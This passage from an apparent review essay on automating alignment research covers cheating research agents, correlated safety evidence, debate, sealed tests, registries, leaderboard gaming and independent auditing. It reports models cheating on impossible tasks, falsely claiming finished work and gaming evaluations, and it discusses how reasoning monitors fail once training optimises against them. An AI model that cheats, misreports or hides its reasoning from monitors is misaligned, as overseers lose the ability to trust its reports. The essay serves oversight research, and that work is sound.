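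An easier additional check is to have people read the highest-scoring trajectories. Nobody can study all 1,601, but reading the top ten is manageable, and an undetected cheat that raises the score a lot is most likely to be near the top.

So far, these defences have been tested on fairly careless agents. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents "are not strongly trying to evade detection", and that an agent more intent on reward might manipulate evaluations, select lucky runs or tamper with the scoring. Even the August agents that set out to mislead the reviewer wrote down their plans, where the later monitor could read them. The researchers propose testing monitors against agents that deliberately simulate misbehaviour, and training research agents to be easier to monitor. The training would need care, because in earlier work cited by Li and colleagues, monitoring a model's reasoning caught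 reward hacking but became fragile once training optimised against the monitor. A team could end up with agents that still cheat but no longer reveal it in their written reasoning.

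## Combining many results into one judgement of safety

Even if every agent is honest and every result is correct, a developer with a thousand results still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Bowkis and colleagues call the judgement behind that decision an overall safety assessment. It combines many pieces of evidence into one estimate of how likely the model is to be safe. They argue that automated research could produce an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

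In one scenario, AI agents and human researchers work together to align the next generation of agents. The team estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. One overconfident estimate could therefore lead to misaligned agents working on every later generation.

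### The argument

Researchers can't directly test the property they care about, because they would have to give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see whether it does. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activations, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the real model. That judgement can be wrong even for a simple fault, as shown by the jailbreak gains that didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

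One proxy is rarely enough, so the assessment has to combine results from many. This is hard because the studies are not independent. They share methods and assumptions, the agents that produce them share weights and training data, and the people who review them share biases. As a result, the combined estimate can be far too confident even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues note that this happens reliably in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less reliably in psychology. In alignment, an error may only come to light when the AI is deployed. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify". They differ from tasks that are merely expensive to verify, such as training a large model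 for weeks. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over the expensive tasks much sooner than the unsafe ones.

Developers can safely check for many faults after release. They could probably catch and undo most of the ten August faults this way, just as OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The argument applies mainly to a model that behaves well until it can do irreversible harm, the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

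### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each with evidence that a new agent is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how agents behave. If the theory is wrong, the agent is much more likely to be scheming than the ten papers suggest.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the combined evidence from many studies can be. Suppose a safe model passes every study and an unsafe one passes each study half the time. Each pass then favours safety by 2 to 1, and ten independent passes favour it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. A developer who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 0.1%.

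Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case any model would pass all ten studies. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten is

$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.101$$

A safe model is still certain to pass, so the ten results favour safety by only 1/0.101, or about 10 to 1. The developer should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 9%, more than ninety times the earlier figure.

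In general, if $q$ is the probability that the assumption is false, $n$ passes favour safety by

$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)\,2^{-n}}$$

to 1. This can never exceed $1/q$, however many studies there are.

| Studies passed | Independent | 10% chance of a shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

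If there is a 10% chance that ten studies share a flaw, ten more studies add almost no evidence. One experiment that reduced this chance to 1% would make the evidence from the original ten about nine times as strong.

The result also depends on how often a safe model passes. If a safe model passes each study 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40%, each pass still favours safety by 2 to 1. But ten passes out of ten now favour it by only about 2 to 1 overall. Even a safe model would rarely pass ten working tests out of ten, so a perfect record suggests that the tests are broken. Eight passes and two failures would favour safety by about 28 to 1. Models never fail broken tests in this example, so the two failures show that the tests work. A developer whose model passes hundreds of similar tests without a failure should check the tests.

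Real correlations are harder to model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be correlated even when no two of them are, and that the pattern can change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

### Why automated research may hide errors better

Human research also contains errors and shared assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why these may be harder to find when agents do the research.

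Training agents on human approval creates optimisation pressure that removes the errors reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Current models still make many errors that people can catch. In tests that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. But the testers could recognise cheating on the coding tasks because they knew the tasks were impossible, and reviewers have no such check on a judgement about what an experiment means.

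Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A solution for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow. There is little sign of this yet, since people could easily check the April agents' methods, but those methods were small.

Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes as one another. There is good evidence of this for models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The effective number of independent judges is

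$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.5.

Choosing a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another type of automated judge, make correlated errors, although it tested only two decision models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

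Agents are also beginning to write their own tests, as some did in the Arcadia Impact runs. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in such a test would affect every later study that tries to improve the score on it.

### How much people can check

The fifth reason is volume. One person spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,601 papers from the two-day August searches would need more than 13 weeks of full-time work to read them all.

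Reviewers of AI software already seem stretched. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines code changes in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per line on changes made with AI fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate, roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on almost three times as much code. The rate for other changes also fell, to 46%, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop, though some of those changes probably involved undetected AI use. The number of comments is also only a rough measure of attention.

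These projects may not be typical of frontier companies, but Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

Their remedy is the comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without AI help. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on that work. Auditors need to check only a sample. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no real-world experience with the idea. The audit also tests only whether people understand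 the work, so a team could pass on all ten studies in the example and still believe the studies' false assumption.

Reviewers can also reduce the risk of overconfidence by giving AI-generated research less weight, so that a thousand AI-generated papers change their minds only as much as ten careful human ones would. But this gives up much of the benefit of automation.

### Evaluating the process as well as the output

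Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because people rarely judge research by its content alone. A reader deciding whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the text (output-focused evaluation, in Carlsmith's terms) or consider who wrote it and how (process-focused evaluation). For AI agents, evidence about the process could come from interpretability tools and from experiments on how their behaviour generalises. If agents stay reliable as checkable problems get harder, that gives some reason to trust them on problems nobody can check.

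Process evidence can reduce a doubt that all the studies share, which more studies can't do. But it also creates a new shared assumption. If a developer trusts a thousand studies because it trusts the agent that produced them, a mistake about that agent undermines them all. Carlsmith acknowledges that good process evidence is harder to get for AIs than for human colleagues, who can often be assumed to be trying to do good work. A scheming AI could also distort the evidence.

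Carlsmith also takes comfort from other sciences. Biologists, too, have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and companies that want AI to cure diseases have strong reasons to solve that problem. But he cautions that errors in other fields may do less harm and that the solutions may arrive too late. A commenter on his essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that capabilities work can be checked against objective measures such as revenue and can recover from failure, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

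The two sides disagree less about combining evidence than it first appears. Carlsmith accepts that making a safety case is at least partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate assessment of risk. He hopes that people can do this for agents about as good as the best human researchers, and that those agents can then help improve the methods of evaluation. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the whole path to superintelligence, along which people would depend on agents for more of the judgement.

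Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, has since cofounded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, an interview recorded in June 2026, he thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but lack compelling evidence.

### Keeping to work that benchmarks can grade

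Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using benchmarks to judge each fix, which they say makes the work "comparatively safe to automate". Because an agent can't succeed just by persuading a reviewer, individual results deserve more trust, provided the agent has not gamed the benchmark.

Testing many methods in parallel does not make the results easier to combine. All ten main searches shared a harness, relied on small target models, and used the same AI model as both researcher and monitor. Ten successes are therefore much weaker evidence that the approach would work on a frontier model than ten independent successes would be. Testing a hundred more variants from the same family would help researchers tune that family but would barely address these shared limits.

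Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results establish overall safety. They describe the benchmarks and audits as proxies and point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve. They suggest training a model to forecast a new model's failures from those of earlier generations. Researchers could test the forecasts on past models whose failures they know, though a failure with no precedent would be the hardest to predict.

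### Debate and other ways of dividing the problem

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise work they could not judge on their own. In AI debate, one of the best-known proposals, two AI systems argue about whether an output is correct and a person judges the argument. If the honest side can point to one faulty step, the person has to check only that step.

A dishonest debater could make a long argument whose flaw is too hard for the other side to find. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, addresses this for problems that are sufficiently stable. Roughly, a problem is stable if small errors about its parts don't change the answer to the whole. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, but for the same class of problems. A safety assessment may not be stable in this way. In the example of the ten studies, the result is about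 10 to 1 if the chance of a shared flaw is 10%, but about 91 to 1 if the chance is 1%.

Correlated evidence causes a more basic difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues explain that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities. Ten debates could each correctly conclude that one study favours safety by 2 to 1. Multiplying the results would give 1,024 to 1, which would be unjustified if the studies shared an assumption that might be false. A debater who knew about the assumption could object to the multiplication. The judge would then have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false, and experts may disagree about that too.

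Dividing a problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Carlsmith doubts that they always are, since a huge team of average crowd workers would probably struggle to evaluate new string theory research even if it were split into small tasks. There is little practical evidence either way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier company using such protocols in production. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters may reveal information in the transcript that they should not.

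### Fewer studies, known answers and clearer writing

Bowkis and colleagues also propose condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check closely. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the condensed version would be scored on how accurate those predictions are. This seems safer than having an agent pick the most important existing papers, which would require people to trust its choice. However, a condensed version would also score well if it repeated a false assumption shared by all the original studies. Condensing would make the assumption easier to notice, but people would still have to test it.

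Researchers can measure an agent's judgement more directly on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of projects completed after the agents' training data ends, and comparing the agents' next steps with what people did. The Princeton evaluation of agents' papers was similar. Researchers could also ask agents to predict sets of correlated events. Treating the events as independent would make the predictions measurably worse, so this would test the skill that the ten-study example requires. However, recent completed projects are scarce, and good judgement on solved problems may not carry over to AI systems unlike any that people have studied.

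Clearer writing would help reviewers with what remains. The papers that the August harness required are a start, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest also requiring agents to point out their important decisions. If developers also train agents to write legibly, the choice of reward matters, because rewarding reports that people find clear and convincing would teach agents to persuade and make the remaining errors harder to see.

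A better reward would depend on whether readers find the errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could provide such a reward. A red team has an agent hide errors in a body of research, and a blue team looks for them with AI help. Developers could then favour the writing style that helps the blue team catch the most errors. However, this would prepare reviewers only for the kinds of error the red team thinks to plant.

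## Who should hold the tests and judge the results

In the August study, one team chose the benchmarks, built the harness, kept the test data and wrote up the results. This is normal in machine learning, and Chen and colleagues were open about the weaknesses of their method. But readers have to trust the team at every step, and the same arrangement would look much worse if a company used it to justify releasing a product. In some other sciences, people who gain nothing from a good result handle several of these steps.

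The known failures suggest which steps to hand over to others. The best of 150 scores misleads a reader who thinks it is the only one, so somebody has to keep a public record of every variant. Agents tune their methods to any test they can query, so somebody outside the search has to hold a sealed test and limit how often the searchers use it, for example with one-bit feedback or the REUSE rule. A good score may also come from a lucky seed or a lucky program, which a second group can discover by rebuilding the method from its description. Somebody also has to replace test items as they lose their value with use. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the results support the claim, preferably a person with no financial stake in the decision.

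The August harness keeps a good record, but the team running the search owns it. Outside checks on conclusions are much rarer. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that complete the research loop without a person. Seven check results only by mechanically re-running them, one relies on its authors' word, and the only one with external validation predates language models.

### One method, from registration to verdict

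Suppose a company wants to show that its agents can fix sycophancy in a small model. Before the search starts, it files a registration with an outside registry, naming the target model and the open benchmark the agents will use. The company also registers its claim that the chosen method will raise the rate at which the model holds firm by at least ten points and lower its instruction-following score by at most three. The company may use the sealed test twice.

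A separate testing body holds 2,000 sealed conversations. They include angry users, users who turn out to be right, and questions about medicine and tax, none of which appear in the open benchmark. The agents train 150 variants in two days. The software sends each variant's code and score to the registry as soon as it has them, so the company can't leave out the failures later. On the open benchmark, the best variant raises the share of firm replies from 40% to 70%.

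The company gives the testers its training code and a one-page description of the method. The testers run the code with five new seeds. A university group that has never seen the code writes its own version from the description and also trains it with five seeds. On the sealed conversations, the untrained model holds firm 40% of the time, the company's version averages 58%, and the university's averages 54%.

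With 2,000 items, the company's 18-point gain has a margin of error of about three points, so it exceeds the registered threshold of ten. The original gain was 12 points larger, and the difference may be due to luck, overfitting or harder questions. The university's 14-point gain suggests that most of the company's remaining gain comes from the method rather than from one particular program.

Instruction-following falls by four points on 1,700 prompts, with an interval from about 1.6 to 6.4. The interval includes losses of more than three points, so the method fails that part. The company learns only which part the method passed and which it failed. It adds ordinary instructions to the training data, both groups retrain, and the company uses its second test. This time the measured loss is zero, give or take 2.4 points, so the method passes.

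An adjudicator who works for neither the company nor the testers then publishes both attempts, the scores of all 150 variants and the verdict. The method makes this model less sycophantic in conversations like these, with little loss in how well it follows instructions. The verdict doesn't cover larger models, other faults or what happens after further training. If the company had failed twice, it would have had to register again and wait for new conversations.

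### Sealed answers in biology

The closest precedent for the sealed test is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that began in 1994 and runs every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes are still unpublished but which laboratories have worked out or soon will. Each team receives only the sequences and submits up to five predicted shapes per protein before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

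*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) reports that in the 2020 round of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold located the backbone of a typical protein to within 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Biologists might have doubted such a large improvement for years if DeepMind had chosen the proteins. They could quickly accept that it was real because nobody outside a few laboratories had the answers.

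CASP has an advantage over alignment research because its answers are facts about nature, and laboratories that study proteins for their own reasons supply new targets for every round. In a sycophancy test, somebody has to invent each conversation and decide what a good reply would be, and reasonable people may disagree. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a protein has the same shape whether or not anyone is assessing a prediction of it.

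### Registered trials and strict thresholds

The best-known example of registration comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). The US trial registry opened in 2000, and they found that registration was strongly associated with null results. Industry sponsorship and the use of placebos did not explain the change.

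This is striking, but it is only a before-and-after comparison, and ordinary care for heart disease was also improving, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. Registration also achieves little unless somebody checks the published paper against it. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They found that 58 trials had discrepancies that needed a correction letter, and the journals published only 23 of the letters.

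A drug trial usually tests one treatment, fixed in advance, over several years. An alignment search produces a new variant every hour or so, and each depends on the last, so a registration filed at the start can't list them. A team can still fix the final comparison in advance, as in the invented example. Readers can then see from the running record how hard the team searched for the method that entered that comparison.

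Geneticists faced a problem closer to the statistical one. In the 1990s, researchers would pick a gene, test it for a link with a disease, and publish if the result was significant. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) examined 166 reported links that researchers had studied at least three times and found that only six replicated consistently.

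The field then adopted a threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for common genetic variants and came to expect replication in a separate group of people. The threshold is a Bonferroni correction, 0.05 divided by the roughly one million independent tests in a search of the whole genome. It applies even to a team that tests only one gene, because other teams are testing the rest.

The genome limits how many tests geneticists can run, but nothing similar limits the number of alignment methods, so any fixed threshold for them would be somewhat arbitrary. The geneticists' threshold would also be unusable on today's benchmarks, because a variant tested on 200 items would have to beat a fixed score of 50% by about 19 points. Geneticists made their threshold workable by recruiting far more participants, and larger benchmarks would help alignment researchers in the same way. Requiring replication in new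 data, as geneticists do, seems easier than adopting their threshold.

### A public leaderboard with private attempts

Machine learning has its own precedent in Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators, rather than the models' developers, hold the test and turn millions of votes into a score for each model. Visitors renew the test every day with new prompts.

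*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unnamed variants, see the scores privately and publish only the best. For a long time, there was no public record of these tests. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private variants from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made public one model, which ranked second.

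Singh and colleagues tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, so it shows only that chance can move a model several places.

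How much a developer can gain this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

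Much of the disagreement stems from different levels of noise in the scores. The intervals for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. With an error that large, the best of 27 equally good variants would appear about 22 points stronger than it is. The operators' figure implies a standard error of about five points, which is plausible with more votes. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the simulated gain is real. As LMArena points out, helping a developer find its best model is a legitimate use of a test.

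The operators also say that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

Among their five recommendations, Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on simultaneous private tests, for example three per developer. LMArena's operators instead proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. On 18 September 2025 they then adopted a broader rule, recorded in the *Leaderboard Changelog*, which marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes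 arrive after release.

Arena's rules as of April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keep that label. If a model appears on the site before its general release, the developer must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles.

New votes are a good remedy for the winner's curse, for the same reason that retesting a winner on new items is. But readers can't learn from them how many variants a developer tried. New votes also don't help if a developer has learned from 27 private tests what visitors like to read, because a model tuned to those tastes will keep pleasing new visitors. An alignment registry would need both a retest of the winner and a count of the variants tried.

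### Checking that the search found something

A sealed test can show that a method works without showing that the search contributed anything. A new agent with the same reading list might have reached the same score without any feedback. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol to test whether the search contributed. The protocol has three stages, called gates, and researchers must register the task, the budget and the analysis before the search begins.

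The first gate is the familiar requirement that the result must beat a baseline on sealed data, after allowing for uncertainty, by at least the smallest useful gain specified in the registration.

At the second gate, new agents try to match the result. These challengers get the same model, tools, budget and starting data, and every web page that the original agent read. They don't get its history or any new measurements. They may use any valid method, and if even one comes within a small tolerance of the original score, the claim fails. If none of $n$ independent challengers succeeds, the highest plausible success rate is

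$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. With $\alpha$ = 0.01 and 96 challengers, the result is 4.68%, just under the protocol's limit of 5% in these audits. That still leaves room for a rare success. If the true rate were 1%, 96 attempts would miss it about 38% of the time.

The optional third gate tests whether feedback helped. The two agents in each pair start from the same point, but one receives true results while the other receives neutral messages with no measurements. A separate check, on problems that need no feedback, tests whether the neutral wording itself has an effect.

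Ning and colleagues applied the protocol to two real datasets, one on the resistance of yacht hulls and one on radar signals. For each, an agent had to complete a table showing how 16 versions of a small prediction program perform. It started with two results, could measure eight more and had to predict the remaining six. The score measured how well the completed table showed the effect of each design choice.

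| | Yacht | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score needed to match it | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best of 96 challengers | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| New agents with true feedback that matched it | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| New agents with neutral feedback that matched it | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

None of the 96 challengers succeeded on either dataset, but their task was harder than the original agent's. The evaluator copied the original agent's eight measurements into its table, filling half of it. The challengers couldn't measure anything, so they had to guess that half. Each audit also included 45 control runs, in which an agent copied a marker from one file to another and submitted it. All 45 succeeded, so broken software probably didn't cause the challengers' failures, but the control runs don't show that an agent can do research.

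The repeat runs are more informative. Even with true feedback, new agents reached the original yacht score less than a third of the time. If an alignment team reported only one excellent search, readers would not learn about this kind of unreliability.

The third gate was inconclusive on both datasets, though two artificial tasks passed all three gates. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves, and no outside authority has issued a certificate. They haven't tried the protocol on alignment methods.

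The audits of the artificial tasks cost only $54 and $61, but an alignment audit would cost far more. If the original search trained 150 variants, each matched challenger should also get 150 attempts. Ninety-six challengers would then need 14,400 training runs, or 7,200 chip-hours at half an hour each. That is about nine times the training in the whole August study. Ten challengers would need 750 chip-hours, but if all ten failed, the result would rule out only success rates above 37%. Most teams would probably do better to use that computing time for replication, unless they want to claim that automated search was necessary.

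### Separating the guide from the verdict

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case for protected tests by comparing automated research with fuzz testing. A fuzzer looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. Most runs reveal no bug, so the fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reached and concentrates on inputs that reach new parts. This record guides the search, but a crash or another detected error determines whether there is a bug.

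Most automated research systems use the same score to guide the agent and to judge its claims. He and colleagues want an easily computed signal to guide the agent and a separate, protected test to judge its claims. The test would return only a broad verdict to the search, so the agent would not get a score from it to optimise.

They support this with an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competition tasks in which agents submit the solution with the best validation score. Choosing the solution with the best test score instead would have raised the share of tasks that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gap is luck, since picking the highest test score favors solutions that scored well by chance, but it still suggests that validation scores are an imperfect guide to which solution will do best on the test.

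He and colleagues ran an experiment in a simulated world with three hidden kinds of particle. An ordinary agent found a law that predicted the particles' paths within the required tolerance, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. The wrong law would have passed a sealed test of predictions alone. The researchers then showed the agent how badly its law fitted its own data and which conditions it hadn't explored. With that guidance, it found the right law and scored 1.0. They present this single example as proof that such a result is possible.

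The experiment concerns guidance more than protection. That protected tests reduce false discoveries is still a prediction, though He and colleagues describe how to test it by comparing, in a finished search, the errors among results accepted on the guiding score with those among results accepted on protected evidence. The 1,601 August variants would suit this test well. It would require a new set of sealed items but no new search.

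The analogy is weakest for judging results, because a crash is hard to dispute, while two experts can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model deceived anyone. A sealed alignment test therefore needs a published rubric and some measure of how often its judges agree.

### Who could do this now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best placed to hold the tests and judge the results. The government funds it, it sells no models, and companies have given it access to frontier models. Its July 2026 report of cheating in all its capability evaluations shows that it will publish results the developers may not like. However, its access to the models has largely depended on the companies' cooperation, and Anthropic is among the backers of its Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research.

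Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Under its former name, CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to models before and after release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed US framework, argues that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The framework would rely on private assessors, a profession that barely exists. Government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

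METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. This puts it in a stronger position than a paid consultant, but a company that dislikes METR's findings can decline to cooperate next time.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have now agreed to hire their own external safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

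International commitments are looser. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, commits them to outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's report on the signing, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, notes that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

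Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing:

| Proposal | Who tests | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
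| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve a model before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of these is law. They also concern finished models, so an evaluator could run every test they require without learning how many alignment methods a company tried or how it chose among them. A regulator that wanted to know this would also have to ask for the search record.

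Conferences and journals can demand such records from researchers. In 2005, many leading medical journals began refusing unregistered trials, which did much to make registration normal. A machine learning conference could require researchers to submit the number of variants they tried, the code for each and the result of one sealed test. Fa and Culjak suggest that publishers also require an analysis that reviewers can run, and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to break its main claim.

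STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules in response to AI. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that an author may submit at most five papers. Every submission is made public with its authors' names and must include a video in which an author explains the work. The rules discourage people from submitting papers they don't understand, and the public list makes failed attempts visible. Even so, the list had reached 1,665 submissions by November. A conference also has little influence over a company that announces its results on its own website.

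### Cost, delay and secrecy

Writing a good sealed test costs much more than running the search. If each item takes ten minutes to write and check, 2,000 items take about 333 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that comes to $50,000, while the agents for all ten August searches cost at most $9,600. The expense is easier to justify if many teams share a test, but a shared test also becomes unreliable sooner. Retraining a small model takes little compute. In the invented example, ten runs for each test take five chip-hours.

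If models change quickly, a three-month review might finish after the developer has replaced the model, so it makes sense to seal only the final comparison and let agents search freely on open data. The law also causes some delay. Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although its emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

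Sealed tests can also leak the first time anyone uses them. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that serves its own model to Arena can collect every prompt the model receives. They also found that some Arena prompts recur, exactly or nearly, from one month to the next, so old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. A company could also collect sealed conversations if an evaluator sent them to its servers. For small open models, evaluators can avoid this by running the models on their own machines.

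That is much harder with a frontier model, because developers keep the weights and training methods as trade secrets. Evaluators could work on secure machines inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, but then they would depend on the company for their equipment. An independent group also couldn't afford to repeat a frontier training run. It could replicate the method on a smaller model, but that wouldn't show whether the result holds at full size. A company could at least publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its search log on the day the search ends. An auditor who later read the log could check that nobody had altered it since then, without the method being made public.

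### Who pays the judge

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money, access or future jobs may judge more leniently. The best evidence on the effect of money comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

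For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. An emission reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about deception. But the design isn't specific to pollution. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and have a second team recheck a sample of their work.

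Auditors' independence won't help if their test is poor. An official benchmark could make this worse, because every developer would have a reason to optimise against it and the body that certified it would be reluctant to admit that the benchmark no longer measured much. Ngo's complaint about bad metrics also applies to those a government endorses.

CASP's organisers handled this by changing the contest after AlphaFold's success, dropping some categories and adding others, including RNA structures. An alignment testing body could set an expiry date for each test and reserve part of its budget for people who try to show that a passing model still misbehaves. It could also let testers write some of the sealed items after reading the method's description, so they can target its likely weaknesses. Scores from different rounds would then be harder to compare, but developers would find it much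 harder to prepare for the test without fixing the fault.
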